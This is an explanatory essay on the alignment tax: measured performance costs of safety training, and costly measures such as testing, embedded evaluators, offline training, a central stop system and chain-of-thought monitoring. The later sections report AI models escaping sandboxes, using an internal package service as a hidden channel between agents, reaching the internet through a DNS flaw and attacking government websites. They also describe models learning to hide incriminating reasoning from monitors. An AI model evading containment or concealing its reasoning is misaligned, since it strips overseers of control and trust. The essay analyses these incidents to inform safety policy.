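# Would an AI Developer Without Competitors Spend More on Safety?

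## The alignment tax and the argument from competition

An AI system is aligned when it tries to do what the people in charge of it want. Aligning a system takes extra training, testing and supervision, and some of the methods leave it slower or less capable. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is what a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a web forum about AI and reasoning, cautions that the word "tax" can mislead, since it covers developers' time, computing power ("compute") and lost performance as well as money. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system works as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a maximal tax, alignment makes the system useless, so people must choose between an unaligned system and none. According to the entry,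 the truth probably lies somewhere in between.

The size of the alignment tax affects how many developers there should be. Several companies now train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and each of these frontier developers can lose customers and investors to the others. A common argument holds that they cannot accept a large tax because rivals who skip it will overtake them, while a lone developer, meaning a single project that no rival can overtake, could accept one. If the argument is sound, rivalry is itself a source of danger, and one project would be safer than five.

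### Origins of the term

The idea of an alignment tax predates the term. In *Aligning Adds Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), a writer and researcher on AI risk, compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One cuts every possible corner and ends with an unaligned superintelligence, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. He proposed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time from start to finish, or two more years, whichever is less. The careful project would therefore take at least four and a half years if the reckless one took three, and at least twelve if the reckless one took ten.

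He supported the figure mostly with examples from engineering. NASA has written almost bug-free code at about 100 times the usual cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. He also expected extra work specific to AI. Programmers would have to build tools for inspecting the system, wait for human reviewers to check its major decisions, and stop to investigate surprises that a hastier team would patch until the program ran. The 50% is a judgement by analogy rather than a measurement, but it is an estimate of added time, which a developer in a race can least spare.

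Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He used the term narrowly, as the researcher Rohin Shah observed in a comment on Christiano's *AI Alignment Landscape* (2019), applying it to getting a system to try to do the right thing but not to the separate job of making the system competent.

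Christiano saw two ways to respond to the alignment tax. The first is to get developers to bear it, which the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, divides into persuading individual developers and helping groups of them coordinate. The second is to reduce it. Researchers can improve the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align, such as those whose beliefs people can read, until they perform as well as the rest, or find ways to align the algorithms that developers already use. Handing AI development to a single developer belongs with the first response, because it changes who is in a position to bear the tax but not how large the tax is.

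The responses interact because the smaller the tax, the less willing developers need to be to accept it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of methods that add synthetic text to a model's training data, argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to implement and reduces general capability only slightly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists developers' unwillingness or inability to accept the tax among the ways a safety technique can fail. Its extreme example is an agreement to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010. The tax would be prohibitive, since the benefits of going further are so large that many developers would do so anyway.

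Researchers at AI companies then narrowed the term to lost performance, which they could test. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) ran the same models with and without a long prompt of exemplary conversations. On coding tasks, the small models did worse with the prompt and the largest did better, though the team warned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) made the argument from competition when they wrote that they wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it gives people an incentive to use models that are more capable but unaligned.

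### What the tax consists of, and when it loses a race

Lost performance is only part of the alignment tax. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, divides the tax into three kinds in his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax exists when the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned model would. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra compute the aligned model needs per use to recover the lost quality. Suppose the developer can close the gap by having the model produce two answers and keeping the better one, a procedure called best-of-2. Every task then takes twice as much compute, so the tax is 100%. If the model needs the best of four answers, but only on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 4 × 10% = 40%. This figure is rough because the other nine tenths of tasks still take one run each, which makes the total 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times the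 original, an increase of 30%.

A development tax is what a developer spends to align a model, in researchers' time, compute, and payments to the people who rate the model's answers. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost between 5% and 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath it. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so the same work on a model ten times larger would have added proportionally less to its cost.

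The last of Leike's taxes is time to deployment, the calendar time between having a trained model and a sufficiently aligned one. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of the essay OpenAI had already built the tools and could do it in about three. Leike did not expect the time to keep falling indefinitely, because at some point the same techniques will no longer align more capable models, and developers will need new methods for checking work that humans struggle to evaluate.

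How much any of these disadvantages matters depends on what decides the competition. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance (how well systems do the relevant tasks), cost (how cheaply people can build and run them) and date (how soon they exist). In one imagined case, AI improves itself so fast that the first project past a threshold gains a decisive advantage, so a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. In a second, AI takes over the economy gradually over decades. Delay hardly matters there, but small differences in price and quality decide which designs spread. In a third, rival factions spend years scheming against each other, and each needs the most capable AI advisers it can get, almost regardless of price.

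So a nine-month delay could be fatal in the first of Kokotajlo's cases. In the second, the delay could be trivial, but a permanent 10% surcharge might be ruinous. Leike thought even 10% could be prohibitive in the market for language models, since business customers can easily switch suppliers. He gave the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He added that the products also differed in other ways, so the example shows only a correlation.

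The tax may also change as AI improves, so a function describes it better than a single percentage. Let *C* be the total investment in capability so far, and *S*(*C*) the total investment in safety needed to keep systems at that level safe, both in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months. The safety tax at that level is *S*(*C*)/*C*. If someone finds a solution that keeps working, *S* levels off and the tax shrinks: 10 units of safety work are 20% of 50 units of capability work but only 5% of 200. If every advance creates new ways to fail, as happens in computer security, *S* keeps rising and the tax may never shrink. The tax could also peak steeply while researchers are still looking for a solution, then fall to a modest level for upkeep. The height of the peak matters most for the argument from competition, because even if all developers could accept a steady 5% tax, some might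 refuse a 50% tax for a year.

Leike's essay gives figures for both patterns in a discussion of AI systems that do alignment research. Suppose each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of this research, which costs 1% of the generation's development budget. Even a 1,000% performance tax on the systems doing the research would raise that share to only 11%, provided the tax does not compound from one generation to the next. If one discovery would solve the problem for good, the percentage hardly matters as long as humanity can pay the full cost before it is too late. A tenfold or even hundredfold tax might then be acceptable. Leike thought such high taxes were tolerable because these systems would not be competing for customers.

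### The argument step by step

Writers usually state the argument from competition in a sentence or two. In full, it has five premises and a conclusion, and different evidence is relevant to each.

1. **Making an AI system safe is costly.** Experiments that compare the same model with and without a safety method can test this directly.
2. **A developer's rivals can skip the cost.** The evidence here is the record of what developers have left out, and of whether any law or customer made them regret it.
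3. **A developer that skips the cost gains on one that pays.** Market outcomes bear on this, as do formal models that work out how large the gain must be to change behaviour.
4. **Competing developers therefore spend less on safety than they would without rivals.** Race models and laboratory games test the reasoning. Data on budgets, staff and compute test whether real companies behave that way.
5. **A lone developer faces no such penalty.** This is true by definition as far as rivals go. Whether other penalties remain is a question about customers, investors and owners.
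6. **A lone developer would therefore pay.** What AI leaders say they would do if rivals slowed down is the most direct evidence, and it is only as good as their word.

The first four steps have wide support among people who write about AI risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race to superintelligence would probably shorten the time available for alignment work and pull resources away from safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's Charter expresses concern about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and treats minimizing the alignment tax as the rational choice for the United States and China, since each fears that the other will win the race. Its evidence includes the closure of safety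 teams at major AI companies, which fits the argument, though a company can disband a team for reasons unrelated to competition. Formal work also supports the argument. In one model cited in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

The early steps of the argument still have weak points. Some alignment work improves the product enough to offset its cost. Leike reported that people on average preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, because a model without such training is hard to steer. *The case for a negative alignment tax* raises the possibility that aligned systems could be cheaper or better overall. Where that holds, competition pushes developers toward alignment, and the argument applies only to the remaining safety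 work that customers do not notice or do not want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that legal liability, coordination among developers and the commercial value of reliable systems can each change the outcome, so competition need not reduce safety in every setting. Leike also limited his claim that companies in a fierce market cannot bear large alignment taxes to cases where nobody enforces common standards. Enforcement would stop rivals from avoiding the cost, so the argument's second step would fail even with every competitor still in place.

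### Could pay, would pay, would be safer

People who favour a single project often treat three claims as one: that it could spend more on safety, that it would, and that the world would be safer as a result. But a project might be able to spend more and not do so, or it might spend more without the world being any safer.

The easiest claim to accept is that a lone developer *could* spend more on safety, because it can take an extra nine months without losing its place. Yet a developer with rivals has some of the same freedom if its lead is longer than the delay that alignment requires. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* contains a version of this view, in which a safety-conscious group needs far more resources than the others and a lead of more than a year. On that view, the number of competitors matters less than how far behind the nearest one is. A lone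 developer also needs money, and if it postpones its products for years, it has to find someone willing to fund the wait.

Whether it *would* pay depends on what its owners want. Leike, who accepted that competition makes large taxes unaffordable, also listed incentives against paying that survive "in absence of any competition": customers will pay less for a weaker model, high development costs discourage investment, and each day of delay loses income from people who would have bought the unaligned version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and some are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, so a company does not bear their full cost and has too little reason to prevent them. A monopolist whose model helps strangers make fake intimate images of someone is no more obliged to compensate the victim than a company with rivals would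 be. The sixth step therefore follows from the fifth only if the owners care enough about safety, or stand to lose enough from an accident, to give up income for it.

The claim that the world *would be safer* depends on what the spending achieves. No level of investment makes a system completely safe. Each level of risk that people might tolerate has its own curve *S*(*C*), and where nobody knows how hard alignment is, those curves lie far apart. A developer could then double its safety share, the fraction of its compute, staff or budget that goes to safety, and still fall well short of what a low risk requires. Conversely, a lone developer that keeps its safety share at 10% but takes four years over work that a race would have squeezed into two gets twice as much safety research done at the same annual budget, and gets it done before the dangerous system exists. It might therefore be safer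 than a competing developer with the same safety share.

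## What alignment methods cost in controlled measurements

The argument from competition starts from the premise that safety is costly, which is easiest to test by measuring lost performance. Researchers give a model the same benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) before and after applying a safety method, then compare the scores. Published results range from a loss of more than 30 points out of 100 to a small gain, and much of that variation comes from the choice of method.

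### Early language models

To make InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to continue text. They trained it further on answers written by people, trained a second model to predict which answers human raters would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 toward answers that the second model scored highly. In the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, the score on the reading-comprehension test SQuAD fell from 69.8 to 52.0, and the score for translating French into English fell from 39.9 to 26.6.

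The team then mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. On prompts that included a few solved examples, SQuAD recovered to 69.9 and translation to 36.8, but this stage of training took twice as long. In Leike's terms, OpenAI had traded most of a performance tax for a development tax. Without solved examples, the score on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, had fallen from 27.5 to 13.1, and the added text raised it only to 15.2.

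Askell and colleagues found that their largest models wrote better code with an alignment prompt, but that the prompt caused a small loss on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. How they formatted the Lambada questions changed the scores far more than the prompt did, so a loss of a point or two can be smaller than the effect of an arbitrary choice about the test.

### Refusal training

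More recent experiments mostly study refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied it to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They trained their main model, s1.1-32B (32 billion parameters), on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses and tested it on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). Before this training, the model averaged 63.4% on the three tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of a separate set of dangerous questions.

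One training set paired each question with a short, fixed line of reasoning and a flat refusal. Training on it cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but the average score fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the ordinary model that s1.1's developers had started from. With SafeChain, a set that has the model reason at length before refusing, the average fell only to 56.3%, but the model still answered 30.8% of the dangerous questions harmfully. Either way, the training took less than 15 minutes on eight processors, so almost the entire downside was lost performance. Sometimes performance fell with no gain in safety. On LIMO, another 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8.1 points while harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

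Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training. Other experiments suggest that it depends heavily on how developers do the safety training. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training models to refuse 4,000 jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. The usual approach adjusts all of a model's parameters, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps them fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

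In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) protected a model's other abilities more deliberately. They recorded its internal activity on 1,000 ordinary prompts, worked out which changes to the model would leave that activity almost untouched, and restricted safety training to those changes. This method, NSPO, added less than 10% to the time per training step. Both teams used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on mathematics.

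| Team | Training method | Successful attacks | Mathematics score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | All parameters, refusals only | 40.1% → 0.1% | 71.2 → 60.4 | −10.8 |
| Mou and colleagues | All parameters, refusals mixed with general data | 40.1% → 16.3% | 71.2 → 61.4 | −9.8 |
| Mou and colleagues | LoRA, refusals only | 40.1% → 7.8% | 71.2 → 70.2 | −1.0 |
| Niu and colleagues | SafeRLHF (older method) | 13.8% → 32.3% | 74.80 → 44.63 | −30.17 |
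| Niu and colleagues | W-DOOR (older method) | 13.8% → 0.5% | 74.80 → 37.15 | −37.65 |
| Niu and colleagues | NSPO | 13.8% → 0.5% | 74.80 → 75.05 | +0.25 |

The teams used different attacks, so attack rates can be compared only within each team's results. In Niu and colleagues' tests, W-DOOR and NSPO made the model equally resistant, but W-DOOR halved the model's mathematics score while NSPO did not lower it. This difference may be somewhat inflated, because the team ran the older methods itself and researchers tend to tune their own method most carefully.

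Results also differ between models. With LoRA, Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.0 point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Mistral 7B lost about 3.5. When Mou and colleagues trained all of Llama's parameters on refusals alone, its MMLU score fell from 54.5 to 9.3. They found that models trained this way refused many harmless requests, so part of the drop may be unwillingness to answer rather than lost knowledge.

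*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of protection to much larger reasoning models. At each training step, the method computes one adjustment to improve safety and another to improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning. The average scores of DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3 points on MMLU. Changes this small are weak evidence of a real gain or loss, since AIME 2024, one of the five tests, has only 30 problems and one more correct answer raises its score by 3.3 points.

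The training also made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless requests, which those five tests did not measure. Before the training, it refused 4.7% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Afterwards it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered this only to 22.3%. The version that refused 47.7% has the same safety scores as the model in the main comparison, so the near-zero loss in mathematics and coding seems to have been measured on that version. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because researchers pick these prompts to be confusing.

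*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) includes such refusals in its definition of cost, which is the usefulness a model loses on harmless queries compared with a counterpart that has had no safety training. Both teams in the table started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had some safety training, so their figures measure the cost of additional safety training, not the total cost.

An average can also hide a large loss on a single task. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers about company filings. This was ordinary preference tuning, with no safety content. Over eight runs, accuracy fell by 0.6 points at extracting facts, 3.5 at writing structured commands and 30 at sorting requests into five categories. The drop in sorting may have been so large because most of the preferred answers were long and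 the task required only a label, but three tasks are too few to be sure. Yuan also found an apparent loss that came from the scoring method. Partway through training, extraction accuracy was 62% when the scorer required exact matches, but 99% when it accepted "Item 1" for "1".

### A mathematical definition

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) gives a geometric account of why some alignment methods reduce a model's capabilities less than others. As a model processes text, its internal state at any one layer is a list of *d* numbers, or a point in *d*-dimensional space. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction makes the model safer and that each capability has its own direction. Young then defines the alignment tax in four steps.

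1. Let *v* be the safety direction and *c* a capability direction, both arrows of length 1, with an angle α between them.
2. Alignment training shifts the internal state by an arrow δ. The length of δ cannot exceed a budget *B*, because developers penalise training that moves a model too far from the original.
3. The safety gain Δ*S* is the distance that δ covers along *v*, and the capability change Δ*C* is the distance it covers along *c*.
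4. The tax rate is τ = cos²α. With several capabilities, τ is the squared length of the shadow that *v* casts on the space they span.

Young's main result gives the largest safety gain available for any chosen change in capability:

Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − Δ*C*²)

Setting Δ*C* to zero gives the safety that a developer can have for free, which is *B*√(1 − τ). NSPO aims at this point.

Suppose that *B* is 1 and α is 120°, so that safety and capability pull partly against each other. Then cos α is −0.5 and the tax rate τ is 0.25. A developer that accepts no loss of capability still gets a safety gain of √0.75, or about 0.87, out of a maximum of 1. Giving up 0.1 units of capability raises the gain to 0.91, and giving up 0.5 raises it to 1. If rivalry kept every competing developer from accepting any loss, a lone developer could raise the gain only from 0.87 to 1. At 150°, the tax rate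 is 0.75 and the gain without any loss of capability is only 0.5, so a lone developer willing to give up enough capability could double it.

The tax rate omits the sign of the overlap, which determines whether a move toward safety raises or lowers capability. At 60°, τ is again 0.25, but a full move toward safety raises capability by 0.5. By the equation, safety and capability rise together at 0°, and capability falls most at 180°. This contradicts Young's description of an angle near 0° as the hardest case, where capability falls almost one for one as safety rises.

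Young also predicts how the tax changes with model size. Some overlap between safety and a capability is inherent in the task. For example, persuasive writing uses the same skills as manipulation, and knowledge of chemistry also helps people who want to make dangerous compounds. Other overlap is accidental, because a model with limited room has to store unrelated features close together. If *m* unrelated capabilities point in random directions, they add about *m*/*d* to the tax rate of a model with *d* dimensions. Forty of them add about 0.01 in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.005 in one with 8,000. The accidental part of the tax should therefore shrink as models get larger, while the inherent part remains.

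Young suggests testing this by measuring the tax task by task across models of different sizes, but reports no such measurements. The theory applies to small changes and typical inputs, and Young expects a higher tax for safety that must withstand deliberate attacks.

### When safety pays for itself

Reviewers disagree about whether the tax can be eliminated. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods for reducing it still leave a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds no basis for assuming a loss is unavoidable and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together.

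Some measurements show gains in both capability and safety. BFPO, another method that Niu and colleagues tested, trains on helpfulness and safety at once. It raised Llama 3 8B's score on school mathematics from 75.4 to 78.3. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 7.5% to 4.2% on one safety test but rose from 3.8% to 7.2% on another.

The commercial case for alignment methods is clearest for InstructGPT. Raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. In tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Few customers would have given this up to regain some points on DROP. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted a model to write text, suggest ideas and answer open questions, and the benchmarks on which InstructGPT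 lost points test little of that.

When alignment improves the product this much, competition leads more developers to adopt the method. An alignment tax of a point or less is still a loss, but it is probably too small to decide a race. Developers with competitors can also use LoRA and NSPO, since the researchers have published both.

This reasoning applies only to the kinds of safety that customers want. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user in their training data. This made InstructGPT more attractive to customers, but also more useful to someone who wanted to steal. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave a list of tips, whereas GPT-3 had only produced more questions.

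Refusal training protects third parties, and commercial incentives can work against it. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on SafeChain refused 2% of harmless prompts but averaged 59% on two safety tests. Their own model, whose training included harmless examples, averaged 96% on the safety tests but refused 22% of the harmless prompts. A company that worried mainly about annoying customers would have reason to choose SafeChain. The argument from competition still applies to that choice, even if neither model scores lower in mathematics.

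### Methods that do not exist yet

All these experiments test existing methods on existing models. The recent ones used open models, mostly with fewer than 35 billion parameters, and most measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb can still deceive its developers when that helps it finish a task. Young's theory has the same gap, since it takes the safety direction as given. If that direction captures only a proxy for safety, a developer can move a model a long way along it with almost no loss of capability and gain little real protection.

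If much stronger models need new methods, as Leike expected, a near-zero tax from today's refusal training is weak evidence about the tax from those methods. It is also unclear whether any known method would be enough for such models. Benchmarks leave out parts of the present tax too, including months of delay, security measures and models that a developer decides not to release.

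## Costly safety measures that competing developers skip

Some safety measures require far more resources than refusal training, such as months of work or a fifth of the computing power they apply to. OpenAI adopted several of them only after an accident. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the models wrote files to an internal service for software packages, used it as a message board between agents that should have had no contact, and reached the internet through it.

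### Telling rivalry from other reasons

Competition explains why a developer skips a safety measure if the developer would adopt that measure were its competitors to disappear while its technology, chips, customers and owners stayed the same. Otherwise, the developer skips it for some other reason, and a developer without competitors would skip it too.

Nobody can directly test how a developer would behave without competitors, so the evidence is indirect. If a developer adopts a measure only in part and calls for a law that would make everyone do more, it is probably holding back because of its rivals, though it may also support the law because doing so sounds good and it never expects to have to comply. If a developer adopts a measure while its rivals are as close as ever, competition did not prevent the measure, though it may have delayed it. Removing competitors makes no difference when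 nobody knows how to carry out a measure, however much they spend, or when informed people doubt that it would help.

Computing power that a developer uses for monitoring is unavailable for training models, with or without rivals, but a lone developer would not have to bid against other frontier developers for chips. Delay also costs a monopolist income, as Leike noted, although a monopolist cannot lose customers to competitors.

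Silence is also poor evidence of omission. A company that has published nothing about a measure may be taking it quietly.

### Longer testing and safety cases

The simplest way to spend more on safety is to test a model for longer before anyone relies on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, and it may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

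OpenAI's review before internal deployment matters because a model deployed internally gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI checks whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of real work from Codex, its coding agent, to see how the new model would behave. Before a public release, it runs more evaluations and automated attacks, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

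OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says developers fall short of them because each new level of capability brings new complexity, a technical difficulty that a developer without competitors would also face.

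Ordinary testing is different, since developers know how to do more of it and it finds real faults. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's systems, it produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by fixing products, changing how it enforced its policies and retraining some of the classifiers that detect misuse. Developers therefore can't easily justify doing little testing by doubting that it works. But more testing takes time, and a developer that delays a release loses revenue and may fall behind rivals.

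Developers have promised to accept some of that cost. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, lists commitments to halt deployment, or development itself, if a dangerous capability emerges before protections against it are ready. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published safety policies. These promises leave room for interpretation. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will "halt further development" at the top risk level, Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the July accident, Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines.

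In August OpenAI decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. It set stricter security requirements, allowed Astra work that met them to continue, and kept a significant number of other jobs paused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1 and described the safeguards for release. The framework arguably permits work to continue in this way, since it requires a halt only until the company has specified its standards. Fear of falling behind competitors would explain why OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, but so would the desire to sell the model, which a monopolist would share.

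### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers usually examine a model for a limited time and on terms that the developer sets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a more intrusive arrangement in which each frontier company would give a team from an organisation such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Bank regulators similarly sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff.

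The case for embedded evaluators rests on companies' control over what they report about themselves. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", according to a line from the essay quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei (2026) reported in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that they had begun work. OpenAI has given outsiders narrower access. It built special configurations of its systems for the UK institute to test, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, wrote their own reports on the July accident. Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at the other frontier companies, which suggests he does not expect all of them to volunteer.

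Letting outside evaluators test a model takes little compute. The main risk to the developer is that an evaluator leaks a trade secret or reports something embarrassing. A developer without competitors would worry less about trade secrets but would have as much reason as any other developer to keep its failures private.

Competition may even encourage developers to let evaluators in. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and he writes that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is his account of his own company's influence, but if he is right, a developer without competitors would have one less reason to let evaluators in.

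His plan also roughly indicates which safety measures he thinks a developer can take while competing. He put embedded evaluators first, as something Anthropic could do alone. He put limits on the speed of progress second, and wrote that these need coordination across the industry, as well as government support because some forms of coordination raise legal problems.

### Security against theft by a state

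A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can train its safeguards away. Ordinary criminals may give up when a target is hard, but a state can recruit employees, tamper with equipment and spend years collecting software flaws that others haven't found. To stop a state, the developer would have to limit who and what can access the weights, isolate the machines that hold them, and watch its own staff closely, all of which slows research.

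OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), written a month after the accident, describes part of the work. The company removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back standing access rights and redesigned its networks so that one break-in should not give access to the internet or other internal systems. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI built these controls mainly to stop its models from getting out. Some would also make the models harder to steal, but the company does not claim they would stop a state from stealing them.

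OpenAI's later tests suggest how far off that goal is. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the systems meant to contain them. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. A state could use comparable models and human spies as well. So part of the gap is due to missing technology, which a developer would not gain just by having no rivals.

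Competition probably accounts for some of the rest, because strict security slows researchers every day, while a theft might never happen. A lone developer would have an unusually strong motive to spend on security, since whoever stole its weights could become its first competitor.

Some companies have publicly released the weights of their models, including Meta with Llama, DeepSeek with R1 and Alibaba with Qwen. Protecting such a model against theft is pointless, and its developer cannot monitor or halt the copies that other people run. Releasing weights is a business strategy that may well be meant to win users from the leaders, in which case a company with nobody to catch up with would have less reason to do it.

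### Offline training and a central stop system

Developers train models as agents by having them practise tasks that involve searching the web and writing and running code. If the practice environment has a live internet connection, a mistake can affect real systems. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI now gives its most advanced models a stored copy of the web instead. 日本時事新聞 describes three barriers around the models: a sandbox that restricts what they may do, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer underneath, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

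These barriers have had gaps. On September 20, an agent working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the training environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. OpenAI's monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August it had said that staff should pause any activity that triggered its most serious alerts if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

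It also built a central system, described in *Control Room*, that connects to every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds. The system acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write an off switch into a program. If the system itself fails, the models stop. Research can involve too many agents for people to watch one by one; OpenAI used 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The 35 seconds begin only after the decision to stop a job, and that decision was the slow part on September 20. OpenAI's monitors now stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet.

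Anthropic has taken a narrower step. According to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026), it restricted internet access in its internal evaluations after its models behaved dangerously, including by targeting government websites.

The timing counts against rivalry as the main explanation for this omission. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing as hard in October as in June, yet both accepted restrictions they had previously done without. Their evidence of danger had changed. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and the accident showed how much that left unmonitored. A lone developer could have made the same misjudgement. Competition may still have made OpenAI require more evidence before it changed its mind. A company that has not had its own accident might also keep treating live access as a harmless convenience.

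### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A monitor can check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before acting, for signs of trouble. As OpenAI points out, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that does not. Developers can easily lose this safeguard. If training penalises a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model can learn to leave out the incriminating part. A developer could also choose a design that does more of the model's thinking in internal numbers that no one can read.

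OpenAI tests how easily it can monitor a model, both during training and before release. Its monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning and can alert staff. The company requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools.

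OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than updating its parameters). If that inference made up half of a developer's total compute, monitoring would add 10% to the total. The actual figure is unknown because OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers, so monitoring does not add the kind of surcharge that Leike feared would drive business customers to another supplier. However, chips that run monitors are unavailable for other research.

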